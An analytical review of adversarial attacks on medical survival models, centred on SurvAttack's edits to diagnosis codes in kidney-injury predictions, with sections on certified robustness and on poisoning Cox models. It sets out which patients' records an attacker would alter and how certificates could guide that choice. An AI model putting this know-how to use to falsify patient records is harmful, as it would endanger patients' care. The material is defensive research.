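The records come from 77,809 patients at a university medical centre between 2009 and 2021, and the event is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues trained CoxCC, DeepSurv, N-MTLR and DeepHit on 69,599 of these patients and attacked the predictions for 3,549 others. Of those 3,549, 565 had an observed kidney injury and 2,984 were censored.

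The paper compares SurvAttack with five baselines. One makes random edits, and three adapt attacks on text classifiers (TextBugger, PWWS and an earlier word-saliency method, WS) by treating codes like words. The fifth, SurvAttack-NoSym, leaves similarity out of SurvAttack's score. The table gives the C-index when each attack could edit every patient's records, with the misplaced N-MTLR and DeepHit columns corrected.

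| Attack | CoxCC | DeepSurv | N-MTLR | DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.711 | 0.693 | 0.624 | 0.653 |
| Random edits | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.517 |
| Surv-WS | 0.329 | 0.222 | 0.305 | 0.092 |
| Surv-TextBugger | 0.113 | 0.086 | 0.011 | 0.078 |
| Surv-PWWS | 0.098 | 0.074 | 0.302 | 0.065 |
| SurvAttack-NoSym | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.099 | 0.067 |
| SurvAttack | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.064 |

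SurvAttack does the most damage to three of the models, though on DeepHit its lead over Surv-PWWS is only 0.0001. On N-MTLR, Surv-TextBugger does more damage, unless its 0.0111 is a misprint for 0.111. The table gives one value per attack and no measure of variation, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues describe only the random baseline as lacking a survival-specific strategy, so the adapted text attacks presumably used the same cohort strategy as SurvAttack. If so, that strategy accounts for most of SurvAttack's performance. Two of the three adapted attacks come within 0.03 of SurvAttack on both Cox-type models, and adding similarity to the score improved the result by 0.002 to 0.04.

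The paper reports that DeepSurv suffered the greatest drop, 63.56 percentage points, and N-MTLR the smallest, 56.47, though it labels both as percentages. DeepSurv's C-index fell by 0.6365 (the paper seems to have swapped the last two digits), which is 92 percent of its clean value. N-MTLR's fell by 0.5647, or 90 percent. CoxCC had the smallest relative fall, 88 percent, but no model with a C-index below 0.1 can be called robust. The reported drop for N-MTLR matches the table only if the table's columns are out of place, since 0.6242 − 0.0595 = 0.5647 but the whole-cohort column gives 0.0588.

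### Sixteen percent of the patients are enough

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues also ran the attack on only the censored patients or only those with observed events, and measured the C-index of the whole cohort each time.

| Model | No attack | 2,984 censored patients edited | 565 observed patients edited | Everyone edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.310 | 0.149 | 0.084 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.206 | 0.089 | 0.057 |
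| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.273 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.142 | 0.069 | 0.064 |

Editing only the observed patients' records does nearly as much damage as editing everyone's, and just as much for N-MTLR. Every permissible pair contains at least one observed patient, so an attacker who can lengthen the predicted times of the 565 observed patients can affect every pair. At 18 seconds per patient, editing all 565 takes under three hours.

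Even random edits can do a lot of harm, depending on whose records are changed. Randomly editing the records of patients whose events were observed lowered DeepHit's C-index from 0.653 to 0.332. Doing the same to censored patients raised every model's C-index, so a hospital that tests a model with random edits could find that tampering appears to improve it.

### Where the damage is

Most of the C-index's fall to 0.06 has a simpler cause than a complete reversal of the ranking, although a value that low suggests one. Splitting the C-index by the two kinds of permissible pair gives an estimate of how much of the fall this simpler cause explains.

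If every possible pair were permissible, there would be 159,330 observed–observed pairs and 1,685,960 observed–censored pairs, so observed–observed pairs would make up 8.6 percent of the total. Their share is larger if many observed–censored pairs don't count, but it can't be much larger. When Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked a cohort of observed patients only, DeepHit still ordered 48 percent of the pairs correctly. If it ordered a similar share of the observed–observed pairs correctly under the full attack, those pairs can't make up more than about 13 percent of the total, because otherwise the correct ones alone would put DeepHit's C-index above the reported 0.064.

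With a share between 8.6 and 13 percent, the observed–observed pairs account for only 1 to 3 percent of the fall in any of the four models. The rest comes from pairs with a censored patient. So the attack mainly made patients who went on to have kidney injury look safer than patients with no recorded injury. That is a serious failure, since hospitals presumably want the model to find these patients. But the attack is close to one on a two-class classifier, and it hardly tests whether an attacker can reverse an order with many levels.

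The cohort of observed patients does test that, and the results are much less dramatic.

| Model | C-index before | C-index after | If the attack had exactly reversed the model's own order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.549 | 0.455 | 0.451 |
| DeepSurv | 0.550 | 0.413 | 0.450 |
| N-MTLR | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.483 |
| DeepHit | 0.559 | 0.481 | 0.441 |

For CoxCC, the attack changed a net 15,000 or so of the 159,330 pairs from right to wrong. None of the models had ranked the observed patients much better than chance, so there was little accuracy above chance to remove. The last column shows what an attacker with enough control over the predicted times could do without knowing any outcomes. SurvAttack had access to every outcome, but it only matched that result on CoxCC and fell short of it on DeepHit.

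The chain of targets may be part of the reason. Each observed patient's predicted time has to end up above the previous patient's, and replacing a code changes it in jumps that the attack can't size exactly. If each patient landed 0.01 above the last, the target would rise by more than 5.6 over 565 patients. In the case study, 11 edits moved the predicted time by 1.7. When a patient can't reach the target, that patient's lower predicted time becomes the next target and the chain restarts. The attack would then reverse the order within each stretch of the chain but not between stretches.

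### What the attacker has to know

SurvAttack uses outcomes that don't yet exist when a hospital ranks its current patients. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues reply that a real attacker would already know which patients are more urgent, and they compare this to the case where every patient is observed. By their comparison, the modest results in the table above are the realistic ones. The C-indices near 0.06 are for an attacker who also knows which patients will never have a recorded event.

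*AI in Dermato-Oncology*, a 2026 study of AI models that assess photographs of skin lesions, involves a similar attacker. The researchers knew the right diagnosis, so they could insert one word naming a wrong one, and accuracy fell from about 60 percent to almost zero. They describe this drop as an upper bound on how vulnerable such a system is in use. SurvAttack's whole-cohort results should also be described as an upper bound, with the qualification that a better search than a greedy one might do more damage.

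SurvAttack also requires a large collection of medical records, both to compute co-occurrence statistics for thousands of codes and to train an encoder. Yet Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues call attacks that train a substitute model "quite unrealistic", partly because they require access to training data. An outsider might be able to use records from another hospital. A hospital testing its own model before deployment already has the records it needs, including the outcomes of past patients.

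Finally, the attack requires many queries to the model. For a patient with 66 codes and, say, three synonyms for each, scoring the edits takes 264 queries before the search begins. A hospital that logs requests would see hundreds of slightly different versions of the same record within seconds.

### The added heart attacks

SurvAttack most often added code 410, a heart attack, which it inserted in 12.4 percent of attacks, followed by 411, other acute ischaemic heart disease, at 9.5 percent. The most common removals were electrolyte solutions, at 3.8 percent, and general symptoms (780), at 3.1 percent. Removals were less concentrated because the attack can only remove what a patient already has, whereas additions can focus on a few powerful codes. Most additions were serious diagnoses because 84 percent of the targets were censored patients whom the attack was meant to make look more urgent.

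Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research in which people with a heart attack had 2.6 times the risk of acute kidney injury. They take this as evidence that the adversarial attack reveals what the models rely on. It also means that the models' response was correct. In a Cox-type model that has learned exactly this effect, adding the heart attack code (410) multiplies the hazard by 2.6. If the hazard is constant, this cuts a predicted mean time of 10 months to 3.8. A model that ignored the code would resist the adversarial attack but be worse for real patients. As with any falsified record, the output is wrong because the input is, and the test can't distinguish a model that overreacts to trivial edits from one that reacts correctly to a false diagnosis. It would help a great deal to report results separately for edits that should change a doctor's opinion and edits that shouldn't.

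The claim that edit counts explain a model's decisions has other problems. A code can appear often in the counts because the synonym rule allows it, because many patients have a related code, or because the encoder hardly reacts to it. The fifth and last visit received 63 percent of the additions and about half of the removals. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attribute this to the visit's importance for the models, but it may also be because the last visit contains more codes. In the case study it held 34 of the 44 codes and received 7 of the 11 edits, so the earlier visits had more edits per code. One patient doesn't prove much, but the percentages need to be divided by the number of codes in each visit before they can be used as evidence of importance.

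The same idea has a legitimate use in counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) develops these explanations for survival models of machines, to help engineers learn how to avoid a failure, which a prediction alone can't do. The change therefore has to be one that engineers can make to the machine. SurvAttack's edits don't have to be achievable in the patient, and deleting a code from a medical record doesn't treat the patient.

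### Earlier attacks on health records

The first attacks on medical records targeted models that predict a label. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) perturbed continuous measurements given to a recurrent network, making as few changes as possible and favouring certain times. They used the attack to screen patients' records for the events and measurements where a small error would matter most, much as Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues later looked for influential codes.

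*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) turned to medical codes with LAVA, a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients and attention weights to choose which codes to change. Attention weights indicate how much each part of a record contributes to the prediction. LAVA cut the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of how well a model picks out the positive cases, from 0.5 to 0.08.

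*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) is closer to SurvAttack because it is also a black-box attack. It targets models that predict heart failure, kidney disease and dementia from insurance claims. It picks a visit, then a code within that visit, and replaces the code with another from the same ICD-9 category. The initial probability of picking each visit or code depends on how much the model's output changes when that visit or code is removed. Reinforcement learning then adjusts these probabilities over repeated trials. Because the choice is partly random, the attack can find combinations that a greedy search would miss.

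An attack succeeded if it flipped a correct label with at most five replacements, in no more than 20 of a patient's visits. In the table below, the middle columns show success rates averaged over three models. The last two columns compare MedAttacker with LAVA on RETAIN, the only model on which Ye and colleagues could run LAVA.

| Predicted disease | Random edits | PWWS | MedAttacker | LAVA on RETAIN | MedAttacker on RETAIN |
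|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1.0% | 10.5% | 11.8% | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| Kidney disease | 1.3% | 14.3% | 14.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Dementia | 1.2% | 14.9% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 14.7% |

PWWS, the text attack that did well in the SurvAttack experiments, again performed nearly as well as a method designed for medical records. Access to gradients helped on two datasets, but the black-box attack did better on the dementia dataset.

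Flipping 12 to 15 percent of labels is hard to compare with lowering the C-index to 0.06. A label flips only if a patient's predicted risk crosses the classification threshold, but a ranking can change greatly when every patient's predicted risk moves moderately. The edit budgets also differ. Five replacements change roughly 3 percent of the codes in an average heart-failure record, which has about 164, while in SurvAttack's case study the number of edits was a quarter of the number of codes. Some of MedAttacker's edits are also much milder. In one example, it lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33 by changing three codes, one of them from chronic airway obstruction to a form of chronic bronchitis. When Ye and colleagues allowed 15 replacements instead of five, the success rate against one heart-failure model rose from 23 to 31 percent. Nobody has published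 how the C-index under SurvAttack changes with the number of edits, which would be a better guide to a hospital's exposure than a single similarity threshold.

### Since SurvAttack

No second direct attack on survival models appears to have followed by the end of 2026. The closest recent attack targets the networks that supply survival models with their inputs. *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) attacks pathology foundation models, which turn a microscope slide into a list of features that hospitals can reuse for diagnosis, mutation prediction or survival analysis. Slides are so large that software has to process them in thousands of small patches. The attack alters only a few patches, and maximizes the squared distance between the features before and after the change.

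This attacker needs full knowledge of the feature network but not the final model or any labels or outcomes, so the main objection to SurvAttack doesn't apply. With noise in 0.1 percent of the patches, accuracy fell by up to 20 percent in the worst cases. However, all six tasks were diagnostic. On a survival model, this kind of attack could change the predicted times, and it might reorder patients whose risks are close together, without letting the attacker choose who moves up or down. It therefore offers no obvious way to get a particular patient a bed.

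Other recent work on survival models deals with flawed data rather than an attacker who edits chosen records. *Distributionally Robust Learning in Survival Analysis* (Jin, Wise and Paschalidis, 2025) fits a Cox model to the worst dataset within a set distance of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses outliers and changes in the mix of patients. On breast-cancer data, its method improved the C-index both overall and for the worst-served group. On a second dataset, FLC, it again did best for the worst-served group but had a worse overall Brier score and likelihood than ordinary Cox models.

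## How an order can be protected or guaranteed

SurvAttack can't prove that an order is safe, because a proof has to cover every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can already prove limits on how far a single score can move, and a short argument turns those limits into a guarantee for an order.

### From bounds on scores to a bound on the C-index

Suppose a certified bound keeps patient i's risk score between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, whatever the attacker does within the budget. If i had the event first and Lᵢ is above Uⱼ, no attack can put j ahead of i. Counting these safe pairs gives

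C-index under attack ≥ (permissible pairs with Lᵢ > Uⱼ) / (all permissible pairs)

This is derived from the definition of the C-index, not quoted from a paper. The attacker can move the score of each of the four patients below by up to 0.2.

| Patient | Outcome | Risk score | Range under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | event at 2 months | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 2 | event at 5 months | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
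| 3 | censored at 6 months | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| 4 | event at 9 months | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.40 |

Every pair except 3–4 is permissible, and the model orders all five correctly. If the attacker can alter every record, the pairs 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4 are still certain to keep their order because their ranges don't overlap. The ranges for 1–2 and 2–3 overlap, so the guaranteed C-index is 3/5, or 0.6.

The real worst case is milder than the bound. To flip both unsafe pairs, the attacker would have to raise patient 2 above patient 1, who can't fall below 0.80, and patient 3 above patient 2. Patient 3 can't rise above 0.75, so only one of the pairs can flip at a time, and the C-index can't fall below 0.8. The bound is too low because it is calculated from each pair separately.

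If the attacker can alter only one record, the other three scores stay fixed. Altering the record of patient 1 or 4 flips no pairs, but altering that of patient 2 or 3 can flip the pair 2–3, so the guarantee is 4/5, or 0.8.

The same ranges can also bound the change in ranking before any outcomes exist. If a share s of all pairs can't change order, Kendall's τ between the clean and attacked rankings is at least 2s − 1. If every record can be attacked, three of the six pairs can't change order, so τ is at least 0. If only one record can be attacked, five pairs can't change order, and τ is at least 0.67.

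How much this guarantees depends on the model. In the earlier example of a linear model with 100 equally weighted covariates, an attack at ε = 0.1 could reverse the order of about 84 percent of pairs, so the guaranteed C-index can't be higher than 0.16, however accurate the model is on clean data.

### Where the bounds come from

Interval methods such as CROWN-IBP, which SAWAR uses in training, produce L and U directly, but the ranges tend to be wide unless the network was trained to keep them narrow. Randomised smoothing works with almost any model. It adds random noise e to the input many times and averages the outputs:

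g(x) = average of f(x + e), where each covariate's noise has standard deviation σ

The average changes slowly because two nearby inputs have nearly the same noisy copies. If one covariate shifts by a tenth of σ, the two distributions of copies still overlap by 96 percent.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, start from an acceptable deviation, here called a. They look for the largest radius R such that

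|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ a for every δ of length at most R

Length here means straight-line distance. The guarantee is centred on g(x), the prediction the user receives. Two earlier methods instead compared the smoothed output with the output of the original model, which would not be in use.

Their simplest theorem needs only V, the variance of the original model's outputs under the noise:

R = σ · √log(1 + a²/V)

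A model whose outputs hardly vary under noise gets a large radius. Their stronger theorem also uses G, the steepness of g at x. The most that g can move under a perturbation of length R is

Δ(R) = √(V − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R · G

The second term is the change along the slope. The first covers the rest of the change and is zero for a weighted sum. For patient B's risk score, with weights 0.8 and −0.5, G is 0.94. With σ = 0.25 and an acceptable deviation of 0.5, using the variance alone gives a certified radius of 0.33. Adding the slope increases it to 0.53, which is the exact radius.

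The second formula is the useful one for an order because it gives each patient a range of g(x) ± Δ(R). A budget of 0.1 on each of B's two covariates allows a perturbation of length 0.14. The formula then gives a range of ±0.133, barely wider than the true ±0.13.

Zhang and Frank tested the method on 100 rotated handwritten digits, where the model predicts the angle, and on 100 photographs of faces, where it predicts age. They compared it with α-smoothing, which estimates how often noisy outputs fall within an acceptable range.

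| Task | Acceptable deviation | Mean radius, α-smoothing | Mean radius, without slope | Mean radius, with slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of a digit | 10 degrees | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Age from a face | 6 years | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

α-smoothing also failed to certify any radius for 6 of the digits and 59 of the faces. The radii are small even so. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, a perturbation of length 0.21 changes each one by 0.0075, on a scale where black to white is 1.

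The face results need more caution. The best radius came with noise of standard deviation 0.75 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which would make most faces unrecognizable. A model that had never trained on such noise might predict the same age for nearly everyone, and constant predictions are easy to certify. On the digits, the model stayed accurate at that noise level. 95 percent of the images had a radius of at least 0.15 and a prediction within 10 degrees of the truth, compared with 39 percent for α-smoothing.

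These certificates hold only with high probability, because V and G are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies. When Zhang and Frank ran PGD against 100 certified digits, it found a successful perturbation inside the certified radius for two of them, in one case at only 0.39 times the radius. They attribute this to sampling error. Sampling error matters more for an order than for one prediction. If each patient's range has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a cohort of 1,000 could contain about 50 wrong ranges, each of which affects many pairs. Being 95 percent confident that every range is right would require reducing each patient's chance of error to about 1 in 20,000, which would take far more noisy copies.

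### Guarantees for the top of a list

Gaussian noise cannot be meaningfully added to a list of diagnosis codes, and search engines have a similar problem with words. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls a ranking certified top-K robust if an attacker cannot move any document from outside the top K into the top K by replacing any of that document's words with synonyms.

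Their method, CertDR, scores many copies of a document with words randomly swapped for similar ones, and averages the scores, which lie between 0 and 1. Each word has a set of possible replacements. If a word and its synonym have nearly the same set, replacing one with the other hardly changes the random copies. Let o be the smallest share of replacements that a word has in common with any of its synonyms. An attack can then raise the document's average score by at most

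1 − (product of o over the words the attacker may replace)

The top K is safe if the gap between the scores at positions K and K + 1 is larger than this limit for every document ranked below position K. The limit grows quickly with the number of words. If o is 0.99 for all 58 words of a typical passage, the gap has to exceed 0.44.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy. Wu and colleagues measured the average of 1/rank for the first relevant document, counting only the top ten. Smoothing an ordinary ranking model lowered this average from 0.443 to 0.226. When they also trained the model on noisy documents, it fell only to 0.364.

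Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, hide words instead of replacing them, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's list of synonyms. Suppose a record has T entries, the model sees k of them chosen at random, and the attacker has changed R. Whenever all the changed entries are hidden, the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The chance that at least one is visible is

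Δ = 1 − (ways to choose k from T − R) / (ways to choose k from T)

For scores between 0 and 1, the average can rise by at most Δ. If 6 of 60 entries are visible and 3 are changed, Δ is 0.28. If 42 are visible, Δ is 0.98, so the limit offers almost no protection.

The theorem in *RobustMask* gives a much smaller limit because it multiplies Δ by two more factors. The first is the average score of the altered text, which Liu and colleagues estimate from randomly placed changes instead of bounding it over all attacks. The second is the probability of drawing one particular set of visible words. Including it looks like a mistake, since Δ already accounts for the probability of the affected sets. With 6 of 60 entries visible, this factor is about one in 50 million, so almost any gap would pass the test. A model that scores 1 whenever it sees a changed word and 0 otherwise exceeds the limit, because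 its average score rises by the full Δ. The certification algorithm includes the same factor, so the paper's main result, certified top-ten rankings for 58 percent of queries against 9.5 percent for CertDR, needs rechecking.

Its results against actual attacks don't depend on the theorem. With 60 percent of words hidden, the success rate of keyword stuffing fell from 92.9 to 33.3 percent, and that of PRADA, a word-substitution attack, fell from 78.6 to 33.3 percent. The table's caption calls these defence success rates, but the text describes them as attack success rates. The clean ranking score on the same queries fell only from 85.7 to 83.6.

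A hospital couldn't use either method unchanged:

- **Patients at the top.** Wu and colleagues assume that nobody attacks the documents already in the top K. An attacker can make a patient who holds a bed look healthier, so the gap has to cover a fall in one score as well as a rise in the other.
- **Additions and deletions.** Both methods replace words one for one, while SurvAttack also adds and removes codes.
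- **The scale.** A Cox risk score has no upper limit, so the hospital would have to rank by something bounded, such as the probability of an event within a year.
- **Missing context.** A web page repeats its subject many times. A record may mention kidney failure once, and a model that sees a tenth of the codes will usually miss it.

The guarantee is also weak. SurvAttack's case study involved 11 edits. If similar codes shared 90 percent of their replacements, CertDR's formula for 11 replacements would allow a rise of 0.69, and few patients on either side of the last bed will be that far apart. Masking does have one advantage, which is that it limits the number of false entries and not their size. It could therefore cover a single wildly false laboratory value, which a small numerical budget can't.

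### Tampering with the training records

None of these guarantees helps if someone corrupts the data before training. For the four patients above, a model with the same constant hazard for everyone estimates that hazard as the number of events divided by the total months of observation. This gives 3/22 per month, or a mean time of 7.3 months. Marking patient 1's event as censored raises the mean to 11 months. Changing only patient 4's event time, from 9 months to 90, raises it to 34 months.

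The weights in a Cox model respond differently because the partial likelihood uses only the order of the times. Patient 4 is already last, so changing their time from 9 months to 90 does not affect the weights. Moving patient 1 from 2 months to 20 puts the highest-risk patient last, and marking patient 1 as censored removes the evidence that they had the event first. In a cohort where most patients are censored, a few more censoring flags would be hard to notice.

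An arXiv search for poisoning attacks on survival models found none. The only result, by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, changes test inputs. The search also covered federated Cox models, which hospitals train together by exchanging model updates instead of patient records, but found only general work on federated learning. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that in some open-source prototypes two or three malicious participants could systematically skew the shared model. Survival models have no obvious protection from such manipulation, because a hospital's partners can't inspect its event flags.

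Poisoning works well on ordinary regression. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) inserted false records into the training data of linear models, choosing both the outcomes and the covariates. In a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, the attack changed the doses of 75 percent of patients by an average of 93 percent. Standard robust statistics gave little protection, because they are designed for outliers that look unusual and these records resembled the real ones. Their proposed defence, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the records with the smallest errors, and it kept the mean squared error within 1 percent of the unpoisoned model's. TRIM doesn't carry over directly to survival data, because the error can't be calculated for a patient who left the study at 5 months when the model predicts 20.

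The distributionally robust Cox model from Jin and colleagues is closer to what a hospital would need. It minimizes the worst-case loss over all datasets reachable by moving the training records an average distance of at most ε. With 500 patients and ε = 0.1, that includes moving every record by 0.1 or a single record by 50. Jin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to an ordinary fit with a penalty on large weights, plus a term for each patient whose event was observed. That term accounts for earlier event times, with a penalty for each month the event is moved.

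This method allows for false covariates and false times, but not for hidden events. The derivation gives every censored patient a loss of zero, even if the patient really had the event. To save computation, the implementation checks only each patient's recorded time and the two times just before it.

Under the accompanying guarantee, the true average loss is, with high probability, no larger than the worst case computed in training. For 500 patients and 95 percent confidence, the guarantee requires ε to be at least 7.7 percent of the distance between the two most dissimilar records. Jin and colleagues tune ε by its performance on held-out data, so their value may be too small for the guarantee to apply. Even if it does apply, a limit on the average loss does not guarantee the order.

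The tests used random damage. One test replaced between one and eight covariates with random numbers in data on 500 heart-attack patients, and the proposed model kept the highest C-index under the heaviest damage. On data about miscarriage in 8,739 women, with 30 percent outliers, the model scored 0.568, compared with 0.554 for the plain Cox model and 0.566 for a Cox model with an elastic net, a standard penalty on its weights. Most of the small gain over the plain Cox model therefore came from having a penalty at all.

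*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, from October 2026, comes closer to testing false survival times. It creates outliers by giving the 2 percent of training patients with the highest fitted risk (5 percent for neural networks) new survival times, as if their risks were reversed. The method reduces the influence of a small share of training patients whom the model fits worst, since they may be outliers, and puts more weight on those who are hardest to fit among the rest, since they may belong to a neglected group. The table gives results for linear models, with a separate column for the worst-served of four patient groups.

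| Dataset | Method | C-index, all | C-index, worst group | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Elastic-net Cox | 0.618 | 0.501 | 0.176 |
| Breast cancer | Outlier-resistant Cox | 0.665 | 0.562 | 0.167 |
| Breast cancer | Two-step weighting | 0.684 | 0.613 | 0.184 |
| FLC | Elastic-net Cox | 0.793 | 0.618 | 0.100 |
| FLC | Outlier-resistant Cox | 0.793 | 0.611 | 0.096 |
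| FLC | Two-step weighting | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.119 |

A hospital that ranks patients might accept the worse probabilities to get the better order, but a hospital that treats everyone above a fixed risk shouldn't. The method also has no certificate, and the outliers used to test it were built by a fixed rule. An attacker who knew the defence could add records that fit well enough to escape the first step but badly enough to gain weight in the second.

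### The price of robustness

A model that gives everyone the same score keeps its C-index of 0.5 under any attack, so 0.5 is the baseline for a guarantee. The four-patient model guarantees 0.6, slightly above the baseline. The linear model with 100 covariates can guarantee at most 0.16, although it would be far more useful on unattacked data.

A model can also look more robust without being so. Dividing all of patient B's weights by ten raises the certified radius for a deviation of 0.5 from 0.53 to 5.3. But it also shrinks the gaps between patients tenfold, so the order is no safer. A certificate for an order should therefore be based on the possible movement relative to the gaps, not on the movement alone.

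Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, measured how smoothing changes the error of models that predict where a car will go next. For one model on roundabout data, the average error was 0.12 metres on clean inputs and 4.99 metres under the weakest attack. Smoothing during both training and use cut the error under attack to 0.49 metres but tripled the clean error to 0.38 metres. By average error alone, this is an improvement only if more than about 5 percent of inputs are under attack. For a second model on the same data, a light version of smoothing lowered the clean error too, from 0.54 to 0.49 metres. The effect on clean error depends on the model, so a hospital would have to measure it on its own model.

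### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Their central point is that a certificate describes the neighbourhood of whatever input the model receives, so if the input is already false, the model can certify the false answer. A classifier that always gives the same class certifies every input but is useless, like the model that scores everyone equally.

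Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate covers only the kind of change it was built for. With 100 covariates, a certified radius of 1 in straight-line distance allows each covariate to change by only 0.1 if they all change by the same amount. Certificates can also help an attacker. Someone who saw the ranges for the four patients would know to leave patients 1 and 4 alone and edit patient 2 or 3. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see the certificates.

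Cullen and colleagues discuss the objection that partial protection is still protection. They answer that the word "guarantee" may persuade users to drop other safeguards. That is a prediction about people, and they support it by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with evidence from users of certified models. Another objection is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who know the limits. Cullen and colleagues think those limits will be overlooked once non-specialists use the tools.

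A certificate for a score can be useful even when the hospital sees a false record. Because distance is symmetric, if the true record lies within the certified radius of the false one, the true score lies within the acceptable deviation of the score the hospital sees. The hospital doesn't have to know whether anyone tampered with the record, but it must correctly judge how much a forger would change it. The German transplant cases show how badly wrong that judgment can be. Under a certificate that allowed only for small measurement errors, a score based on a false dialysis report would have been correctly certified as stable.
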